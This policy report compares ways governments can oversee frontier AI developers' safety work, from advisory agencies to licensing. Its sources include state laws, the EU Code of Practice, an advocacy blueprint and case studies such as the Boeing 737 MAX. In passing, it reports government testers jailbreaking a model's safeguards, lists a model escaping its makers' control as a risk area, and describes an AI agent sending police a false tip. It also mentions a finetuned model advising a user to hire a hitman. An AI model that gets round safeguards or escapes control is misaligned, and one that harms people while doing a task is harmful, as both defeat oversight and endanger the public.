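# How governments can coordinate AI developers' safety work without taking it over

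## What a lead agency does and what it leaves to developers

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what current AI can do. The handful of companies that train these models are called frontier developers, and laws and bills usually identify them by computing power, spending or revenue. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover a company that has used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train one model, which only the largest training runs do. The company must also have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

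AI developers do most of the work of testing and securing their own models. Governments have responded by giving public bodies a role in this work, but they disagree about how large it should be. A lead agency is the public body primarily responsible for overseeing AI safety and coordinating others who work on it. It can advise developers, set rules for them or order them to stop, and a government could in principle do the safety work itself.

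### Safety work on a frontier model

The work starts with risk assessment, in which the developer determines what severe harm a model could cause or help someone cause. ARI's blueprint lists five areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; offensive cyber capability; automated AI research; harmful manipulation, including foreign influence operations; and autonomy, which includes a model escaping its makers' control. Developers usually publish a safety framework that explains how they will look for severe risks and what they will do at each level of risk.

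Evaluations then test what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes an early government evaluation, the US AI Safety Institute's tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024. The testers measured the model's abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, and compared them with those of three other models. They also got past its safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks" (inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse).

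Testing has become harder since then, because many models now work as agents that carry out long series of steps without human prompting. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), cites researcher Sayash Kapoor's simple example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through can miss a large mistake the agent made along the way.

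Safeguards restrict a model's dangerous abilities. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit who can use it. Security protects the model itself, especially its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run with the safeguards removed. After release, the developer watches for misuse and faults, and repairs or withdraws the model when it finds them.

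Outsiders contribute mainly by evaluating models, and developers have to fix any faults they find. Private firms test some models, but the Associated Press reports that the largest developers can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which no outsider could have obtained without their help.

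### Four tasks

Responsibility for a model's safety involves four tasks: doing the safety work, setting the standard it must meet, checking the work against that standard, and deciding whether to release the model. Whoever decides on release also answers for any harm that follows.

Under coordination, the developer keeps doing the safety work and stays responsible for its results, while a public body steers the rest. If the state takes over the safety work or the decision to release, it is replacing the developer.

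In June 2026 the US government moved some way towards replacing developers by choosing who could use a model that OpenAI had built, without a law written for the purpose. President Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order stated that this framework authorised no mandatory licensing or preclearance. But *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 25 June the Commerce Department had placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then pulled its Mythos and Fable models, and the White House had asked OpenAI to confine GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that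 the government was approving access "customer by customer".

A government can have the power to stop a model without replacing the developer as the usual decision-maker. ARI proposes a backstop power, a legal authority held in reserve, to issue an emergency order that lapses after 72 hours unless officials ask a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In ordinary cases, the developer would still decide. Under a licensing regime, by contrast, no model is released until the state agrees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills under consideration in early December 2026, one of which, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create such a regime. Developers would still do the safety work but lose the final say on release, so the bill combines coordination with replacement.

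In practice, an agency that can block any model for any reason controls the release decision, whatever the statute calls its power. How much of that decision developers keep therefore depends largely on whether the law states the grounds for blocking and lets a court review them.

### Five arrangements on one scale

The table orders five arrangements by how much the state takes on.

| Arrangement | Does the safety work | Sets the standard | Checks the work | Decides on release and answers for harm |
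|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | Developer | Developer | Developer, or a firm it hires | Developer |
| Advisory agency | Developer | Developer, with voluntary guidance from the agency | Developer; the agency tests by agreement | Developer |
| Supervised industry body | Developer | Industry body, under the agency's supervision | Industry body; the agency inspects it | Developer, within the body's rules |
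| Direct regulator | Developer | Agency | Agency, or private auditors it accredits | Developer, unless the agency blocks release |
| State-run development | State | State | State | State |

Only the three middle rows are coordination, because pure self-regulation has no public body to steer developers and state-run development has no private developers. The supervised industry body, or self-regulatory organization (SRO), is funded by the industry and writes and enforces rules for its members under a government supervisor. Proposals for AI usually cite FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms.

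Three existing agencies serve as the main cases for comparison.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced in November 2023 and placed in its standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on what Brookings calls a temporary basis. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports, and in autumn 2026 changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence", making the acronym CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's main tasks as testing models for national security dangers under voluntary agreements and helping industry develop voluntary standards. But for much of 2026 the center was short of money, had no permanent head and was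 under growing White House direction.

The UK government also set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as Say reports in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no direct regulatory powers. It tests leading models before and after release, works with companies on their safeguards and informs policymakers about emerging risks.

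The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the EU AI Office within the Commission's department for communications networks and technology. The office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

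UK AISI and CAISI are advisory agencies, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The EU AI Office is a direct regulator. The United States as a whole is harder to classify. In September 2026, Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November, the Associated Press reports, his administration had not said how it would monitor the result. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House then gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and they treat government approval of releases as the administration's current approach. A country can therefore have a formally advisory agency and let developers regulate themselves on standards while officials decide on releases.

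### Why leave the work with developers

The argument from knowledge starts with how little outsiders can see of AI models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, contrasts AI with cars and medical devices. A regulator can buy a car, take it apart, test it and use public physics and engineering to predict how it will perform. But university and government researchers cannot reproduce the largest AI models or the process that trained them, and trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements keep the methods inside the companies. The Associated Press cites the US road safety agency, whose staff crash cars into walls and publish the data, as an example of what AI lacks. Hadfield's comparison suggests that governments cannot simply copy that agency for AI, because developers decide how much of their models outsiders see.

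Developers' own knowledge is limited too. Hadfield writes that nobody has a scientific understanding of why these models behave as they do. In her example, a model trained further on insecure computer code writes insecure code, but also advises a user unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. Developers' advantage therefore comes less from understanding the model than from having the model itself, the training process, the records of use and the people who built it.

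A law can require developers to share some of this, as the EU's now does. Hadfield herself argues for a confidential government registry where developers would disclose a model's size, training data, test results and known risks. The fact that developers hold the models is therefore a good reason to leave the safety work to them, but a much weaker reason to let them check that work themselves.

Current staffing and budgets also limit what a lead agency can do. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office has 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. CAISI has $10 million a year. Teams of this size can test some models for some dangers, but they could hardly also build the safeguards, guard the weights and monitor use at every frontier developer. More money would only partly solve this. ARI expects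 that a government could sustain the expertise it needs but probably not the volume of work, even if it only examined every developer continuously.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign if officials run the tests or pick the customers. A developer in court can point to the official who agreed, and that official has a reason to defend the approval when new evidence turns up. The June 2026 episode gives some support to this worry. Gold found that companies were confused about which agency was in charge, since the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order on Anthropic came from the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision on Mythos and Fable to a contest for influence among people close to the president, in which CAISI's tests seem to have counted for little. It is hard to say who would have been held responsible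 if an approved customer had then done damage with GPT-5.6.

That is stronger evidence against improvised decisions than against state decisions in general. A statute can name the official who decides and still keep the developer liable. ARI's blueprint explicitly preserves liability. No examination result, whether from the government or a private auditor, would give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability.

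### Why not rely on developers alone

Commercial pressure is the most familiar objection. Brookings warns that companies rushing to develop capable models can neglect protection against real risks, and cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The security firm Enkrypt AI found DeepSeek's R1 model more likely than comparable US models to produce malicious code and content related to chemical and biological weapons. This one firm's comparison shows that safeguards differed between developers, but not that haste was the cause.

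Brookings also describes an opposing pressure toward safety, because untrustworthy models scare customers away. That should work when the customer is the one harmed. For example, a bank whose AI assistant leaks account data will look for another supplier. It works poorly for people who aren't customers, such as anyone affected when an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, a case the Associated Press mentions.

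Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $50 million in sales but prevent $200 million in expected harm, of which the developer would bear $20 million through lawsuits and lost customers. The extra month would benefit the public overall, but the developer would lose money on it. Liability narrows this gap between public and private interests, which is a practical reason for coordination to leave responsibility with the developer. But liability works only as far as victims can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, and a catastrophe could cause harm that is too hard to trace and too large for the company to cover.

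Developers also judge their own safety work. A company that writes its own safety framework can pass a compliance check, which tests whether it follows the framework, by promising little. Only an adequacy check, which tests whether the framework is good enough, would catch this. ARI points out that developers can currently revise their commitments at will. Hiring outside auditors does not solve the problem while the company controls what they see. *Increase Federal Government Role* (2024), which the Commerce Department's NTIA published after asking for public comment, already recorded calls for the federal government to certify auditors and set benchmarks for audits.

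These objections are to letting developers set the standard and check the work. They give no reason to think that state engineers would build better safeguards than the developers would. An advisory agency does not answer the objections, because the company still makes the final decision on both the standard and the checks. ARI would give developers "real input" on the standard because of their expertise, but would have the regulator write it.

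## Setting the standard that developers' safety plans must meet

A government that leaves safety work to developers can still decide how good the work must be. Most laws and proposals for frontier AI regulate the developer's safety framework rather than setting rules for the models themselves, such as a list of tests that every model has to pass. The company chooses its methods, and a public authority may or may not have the power to judge whether they are good enough.

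### From a company's plan to a public minimum

In the full process, a developer writes a framework and either publishes it or files it with the lead agency. The agency compares the framework with a minimum standard and sends it back if it falls short. After a fixed period, the agency revises the standard based on what it has learned from developers' frameworks and from testing, and developers update their frameworks to match.

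Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. In its framework, the developer might promise to measure how much the model raises the success rate of people with no laboratory training on a set of planning tasks, and to add stronger filters if the increase is more than 20 percentage points. The agency would have to judge whether those tasks would reveal a dangerous model and whether 20 points is too lenient. If another developer had found a better test, the agency could require every developer to use it in the next round.

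A framework usually covers much more than tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's rules and partly on California's. The sample, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), has headings for monitoring after release, independent outside assessors, reports on each model and how the company divides responsibility for risks.

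A law can also require developers to file information with the government without setting a standard they must meet. Hadfield proposes a confidential registry of this kind, which would not require any particular test either. She argues that governments first need to see what developers are building, and that filings from every developer would give officials the expertise and evidence to decide what to regulate. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration.

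### Why regulate the plan rather than the product

Regulation scholars call this approach management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares it with two older approaches. A technology-based rule requires a firm to take a specific measure, such as fitting a particular filter on a chimney. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires the firm to plan for a public goal and lets it choose the measures.

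In their account, technology-based rules suit industries where firms are similar, because the same solution works for all of them. Performance-based rules suit problems where the regulator can measure results easily. Management-based regulation makes most sense when firms differ and results are hard to measure. Food safety is a standard example. Inspectors cannot test every can for bacteria, and canneries differ, so the law requires each processor to work out where contamination could occur and monitor those points.

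Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement, since nobody can reliably measure how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. It fits the condition about variety less well, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and those models are broadly similar. But developers' methods change quickly, and a rule that prescribed today's best test could be out of date within a year or two. The case for regulating plans therefore rests more on how quickly methods change than on differences between companies.

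This approach is demanding for the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that it entangles government and industry far more than other kinds of regulation do, because officials have to intervene at several stages of production and because "good management" is ambiguous. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe the government as a "meta-regulator", which directs organisations to regulate themselves but keeps the power to check whether their internal management is adequate. On that description, a law that requires a plan but lets nobody judge its quality lacks the government oversight that the method includes.

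Enforced self-regulation is a related but stricter approach. John Braithwaite proposed it in 1982, and he and Ian Ayres developed it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each firm writes its own rules and submits them to the agency, which can approve them or send them back. Approved rules are legally binding, so the agency can punish a firm for breaking its own rules. A firm that won't propose acceptable rules gets standard ones that probably fit it worse.

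This only works if the agency can tell a good rule from a self-serving one and can credibly threaten a harsher alternative. The firm also needs compliance staff independent enough to report violations. Braithwaite recognised that approving rules firm by firm would be expensive and that companies might write rules full of loopholes. The expense looks manageable with so few frontier developers, but the loopholes are a bigger worry because developers know much more about their models than any agency does.

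### What California, New York and the EU require

*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to write, publish and comply with a framework if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, and risks from models that the company uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

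Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about following it. The state can also act against a framework that leaves out a required topic. But the law gives no official the power to reject a complete framework for being too weak. It requires a developer to describe how it reviews "adequacy of mitigations" before release, so the developer judges whether its mitigations are adequate.

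California has in effect adopted half of enforced self-regulation, because companies' own rules bind them but no agency approves those rules. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague promises, since a company can be fined for skipping a specific test it promised to run before every release, but is hard to catch breaching a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". Publication gives companies a reason to be more specific, since researchers, journalists and customers can compare frameworks and criticise a vague one, although they can't require a company to improve it.

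The legislature chose a narrow law. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's sponsors responded to opposition by dropping a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. Those audits could have checked whether safety plans were adequate only if the law had also given auditors a standard to apply.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same list of topics. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More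 Closely with California Law*, however, treats the two states' framework duties as identical. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The act's examples of such extra rules all concern reporting and publication, so the office probably could not use them to set a minimum level of safety.

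OpenAI wants states to stop roughly there. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should align on published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. He has a point about expertise, since judging a biological-weapons threshold may take classified information that a state insurance and banking regulator doesn't have. But federal law has no adequacy check either, so following his advice today would leave American developers without one.

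The EU goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models, under its AI Act, to assess and reduce systemic risks. A Code of Practice details how they can do so. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Code is meant to serve until European standards bodies finish formal standards.

Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, with six vice-chairs, chaired the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter. They took comments from developers, civil society and other experts over several rounds, but neither the Commission nor the developers wrote the Code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. Signatories must give the AI Office access to this framework and assess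 at least once a year whether it is adequate for the risks and whether they have followed it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code an adequate way to comply with the act.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), it focuses enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act and explain how their own measures achieve that, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, so the Code has become a reference point for them too. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

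| Scheme | Minimum for the framework | What the authority can check | How the framework or minimum changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Describe the approach to ten topics | Publication, completeness and compliance | Developer publishes its changes and a justification within 30 days |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Describe in detail the handling of ten topics | Publication, completeness and compliance | Developer publishes its changes and a justification within 30 days |
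| EU Code of Practice | "State-of-the-art" framework that meets the Code's commitments | Adherence to the Code, which includes adequacy | AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years; signatories choose whether to sign the update |
| ARI blueprint (proposal) | Binding federal standard for each area of risk | Compliance and adequacy | Regulator revises the standard on a fixed cycle; safety margins cannot fall |

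The EU is thus the only one of the three jurisdictions whose authority can challenge the quality of a framework. How much this matters in practice depends on the AI Office. The "state of the art" standard is demanding, but developers still propose their own risk thresholds, and officials need enough expertise to explain why a threshold is wrong. Signatories can also withdraw from the Code at any time, though they would lose its benefits and remain bound by the AI Act.

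### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows why a company's own promise is a weak substitute for a public minimum standard. In the policy, first published in 2023, the company promised to delay training or releasing more capable models until it had safeguards that matched their dangers. The policy became a template for other developers' frameworks.

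Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

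A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops while its rivals continue, the world may get equally dangerous models from less careful companies. Outsiders may also learn more about the risks from the new reports than they did from the old policy. But the original pledge was most valuable when keeping it would hurt the company, with a capable model ready, safeguards behind schedule and a rival close. The company that made the pledge also decided to remove it.

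If the pledge had been part of a framework under SB 53, Anthropic could still have changed it, but would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the EU, the AI Office could have asked whether the changed framework was still state of the art, but the Code has no general rule against weakening a commitment.

The episode shows that competition makes a unilateral promise hard to keep, not that Anthropic became careless. This difficulty is a reason to bind all the competitors at once. A federal minimum would cover Anthropic's American rivals and so remove much of the reason for the change, but it would not bind a Chinese developer that doesn't operate in the United States.

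### ARI's rising floor

ARI's August 2026 blueprint would add the adequacy check that American state laws lack. For each of the blueprint's five areas of risk, a developer would have to explain in its safety plan how it tests for danger and why its techniques are sufficient. The developer would also have to set thresholds based on model behaviour or test results, and say when it will notify federal authorities. The plan would have to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment, which would make a pledge like Anthropic's a legal requirement. A named officer would be responsible for the plan, and the regulator would publish every developer's plan in a catalogue.

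ARI separates compliance checks from adequacy checks more sharply than any law in force. It treats compliance as a technical finding that the government could eventually delegate to accredited private firms. Adequacy findings would also help set the next federal minimum, so ARI regards them as policy judgements that the government should never delegate.

In the biological-weapons example, an examiner checking compliance would ask whether the developer ran the promised test and added filters when the result passed 20 points, while one checking adequacy would ask whether a 20-point threshold protects the public.

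The regulator would revise the minimum standard on a fixed cycle, though ARI does not specify its length. It would draw on developers' published commitments and research, CAISI's technical analysis, independent safety research and the combined findings of examinations. Because the regulator alone would write the standard, it could set it above the industry average or even current best practice. If one company proved that a stronger measure worked, the regulator could require it of all of them.

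ARI also tries to address dangers that develop faster than the cycle. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research AI systems are doing, because this automation could speed up progress in every other area of risk. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt further work until they settled the dispute. This gives the developer a strong reason to settle quickly. It also gives the regulator considerable bargaining power, so the statute would need to define a genuine dispute.

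ARI would let the regulator relax technical requirements as safety science improves, provided the public never has less protection than in the previous cycle. The statute would list five areas of risk, so the regulator could add others but could not remove any of the original five.

If the standard rises as developers adopt better safety measures, they may become less willing to try new ones. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), Martin Weitzman analysed how a manager has a reason to hold back if good results this year raise next year's target. Suppose a developer is considering a new system for monitoring staff access to model weights that costs $20 million a year. Today it can try the system and drop it if it proves useless. Under ARI's design, the regulator might write the measure into the standard before the developer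 has decided whether to keep it.

Keeping the measure out of the published framework would not help much, because government examiners would see it anyway. To hide it, the company would have to avoid using it at all, which is worse for safety than using it without publishing it. On the other hand, a developer that already has a strong measure in place may welcome a rule that requires its rivals to adopt it too. Japan's Top Runner programme for appliances, which uses the most efficient product on sale to set a later minimum for all manufacturers, is mildly encouraging. Producers of several kinds of appliance, including air conditioners, improved efficiency by more than the government had forecast. But anyone can measure how much electricity an air conditioner uses, so a manufacturer that does well can advertise it. AI companies get less of this benefit from their safety measures.

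ARI could reduce the deterrent by letting developers register a measure as experimental, with a guarantee that the regulator won't require it until a trial is over. The blueprint has no such provision. It does protect developers from penalties for truthful disclosures about research automation, but that doesn't address the fear of a higher standard.

The objection about outdated methods is harder to answer. Suppose the standard requires 500 hours of testing by human experts, and an automated method later finds more faults in a day. ARI would allow the regulator to drop the 500 hours if the new method gave at least as much protection. But the regulator would have to compare the protection each method gives, and there is no agreed way to measure this for several of the risks ARI lists. An unsure official will probably keep the old requirement and add the new one, because nobody will blame them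 for requiring an extra test. Over several cycles, the standard could fill up with procedures that take time and find few faults.

The minimum standard is therefore safer where it sets a level of protection that examiners can test than where it prescribes a procedure. ARI's nine-year expiry date would eventually force Congress to reconsider the whole system, but a faulty requirement would need correcting much sooner.

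### Evidence from oil platforms and factories

The closest older example of an agency approving companies' safety plans comes from the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 a gas leak on the Piper Alpha platform caused explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. The night crew had started a pump without knowing that other workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before, but in 1990 Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that their inspections were too superficial to test how the operator managed safety.

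Cullen recommended replacing much of the detailed rulebook with safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an operator has identified and controlled the hazards that could cause a major accident. Under 1992 regulations, each operator had to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive and show that the risks had been reduced to as low as reasonably practicable. After a transition period, no installation could operate without an accepted case. The agency thus judged whether safety measures were adequate as well as whether operators complied with the rules, while each operator kept running its platform and stayed responsible for it.

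No fire or explosion on a British platform has since killed nearly as many people. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safety cases helped, because disasters of that size are rare and many other things changed at the same time. Operators fitted better shut-off valves and evacuation systems, and the government moved oversight from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the safety regulator.

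An accepted plan also did not guarantee good practice. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations under its Key Programme 3 and found widespread problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment. Every operator had an accepted safety case, and only on-site inspections could reveal that maintenance had declined.

Safety cases can also fail. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it. The people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the document largely as paperwork. A developer that has released several models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption. AI examiners also have a harder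 task, because engineers understand how gas burns far better than anyone understands why a large model behaves as it does.

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) gives better statistical evidence, though for a weaker kind of rule. In the early 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to write plans for preventing pollution. The factories had to study their use of toxic chemicals and look for ways to reduce it, but they generally did not have to achieve a particular reduction. Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants through the 1990s, using their reports to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. She compared how releases changed at plants in states that adopted such laws and at plants elsewhere, which separates the effect of the laws from national trends.

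Plants that were required to plan cut their toxic releases by nearly 30 per cent relative to the others. The effect lasted about six years and then faded. Perhaps the first plans used up the cheap improvements and left little for later ones to find, or perhaps managers came to treat planning as routine paperwork, but her data are not enough to tell which.

These results support requiring plans even where no agency approves them, which lends some support to SB 53. They also support revising the minimum well before six years have passed. But planning requirements may do less for AI safety than they did for factories. A factory that wastes less solvent saves money, so a planning law may have drawn managers' attention to savings they had missed. Delaying a frontier model for more safety work usually costs its developer money, and a plan alone won't change that. In *Management-Based Strategies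 for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese likewise warns that such methods do not always change firms' performance much.

### Who defines the measurements

A regulator with full legal authority over the standard may still depend on developers for the measurements behind it. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law under which CAISI would work with frontier developers, academics and security agencies on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up AI development. Developers would share their own measurements with CAISI, and outside assessors would evaluate them using CAISI's methods.

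In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this lets industry shape the substance of the standard even if CAISI formally writes it. "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous," she writes. Congress might, for example, require extra safeguards for models that make AI research "substantially faster". If the agreed test covers only short programming tasks, a model that can plan a whole research project might fall below the threshold, and its developer could honestly comply with the standard without adding those safeguards.

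Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable because the companies hold much of the expertise. She proposes that CAISI keep the final say on the content of its methods, publish them and have independent researchers validate them. She also argues that an agency revising binding rules should invite public comment and give reasons for each change, which would let outsiders see where a developer's suggestion had been adopted.

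Her criticism of OpenAI's proposal also applies to ARI's. ARI would have the regulator write the standard, but it chose the five areas of risk in its blueprint "with current developer testing capabilities in mind". That is practical, since a standard that nobody can test is hard to enforce. But the standard could then leave out dangers that developers have not learned to measure, or have not tried to. An agency can guard against this by funding tests that developers didn't design and by running some itself.

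Careful procedure takes time. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. A similar delay in defining "severe risk" would leave no standard for judging whether safety plans are adequate. An agency could start with a provisional standard for dangers it can already test, such as help with cyberattacks, and publish it with its reasons and the developers' comments. For loss of control, where Khan finds no accepted measurement, the first standard might have to require developers to explain and defend their own tests, and set a date by which the agency must replace that requirement with a firmer one.

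## Delegates and inspectors inside the company

A binding standard achieves little if only the developer's managers can see whether the company meets it. An overseer can get access to the company's records and staff by authorising some employees to act for the regulator, by stationing government inspectors on site, or by having outside evaluators work inside the company.

| Arrangement | Who employs and pays them | What they can see | Whom they report to | Who can remove them |
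|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineers acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Boeing | What they learn as employees, including unfinished designs | Boeing's delegation unit, with a direct line to FAA advisers since the 2020 reforms | Boeing or the FAA |
| Resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The NRC, which recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry | The plant and its records, with the same access as plant staff | An NRC regional office | The NRC |
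| Federal Reserve teams at large banks | A regional Reserve Bank | Internal reports, risk models, staff and executives | The Reserve Bank and the Board in Washington | The Federal Reserve |
| METR's team at Anthropic | METR, which planned to use its own funds | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's risk staff | METR, which publishes its findings | METR, though Anthropic could end the arrangement |

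### How the FAA delegates work to Boeing

Before airlines can fly a new type of airliner, the FAA has to certify that its design meets the safety rules. This takes thousands of technical findings, and for decades the agency has let private engineers make some of them. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

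Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a manufacturer, and they answered to FAA staff for their delegated work. A 2005 rule created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Under ODA, the FAA authorises a whole company, which picks and manages its own delegates. Boeing received this authority in 2009. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the company had about 1,500 delegates, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people.

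For each new aircraft, Boeing and the FAA agree on certification plans that list the relevant rules and describe how the company will show that the design meets them. The FAA decides which findings of compliance to make itself. For the rest, Boeing's designers produce the tests and analyses, and a delegate reviews them and signs a statement that the design complies. The FAA supervises the delegates and issues the final certificate.

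The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing as the programme went on. It delegated 28 of 87 certification plans at first and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The first version worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, needed readings of both the wing's angle to the air and the aircraft's acceleration, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

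In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It dropped the acceleration condition and let the software move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger the system repeatedly close to the ground. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had filed no certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the new low-speed function, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that Boeing's documents described MCAS in fragments, so the FAA could not easily assess it as one system.

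In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

The delegates could have given the FAA the information it lacked, since they worked among the people who had it. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes several occasions when they did not. In a 2012 simulator session, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Delegates knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

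The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the delegates who answered, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures show that many delegates doubted they could safely do the job the FAA had given them, though they don't establish that pressure caused any particular decision on MCAS.

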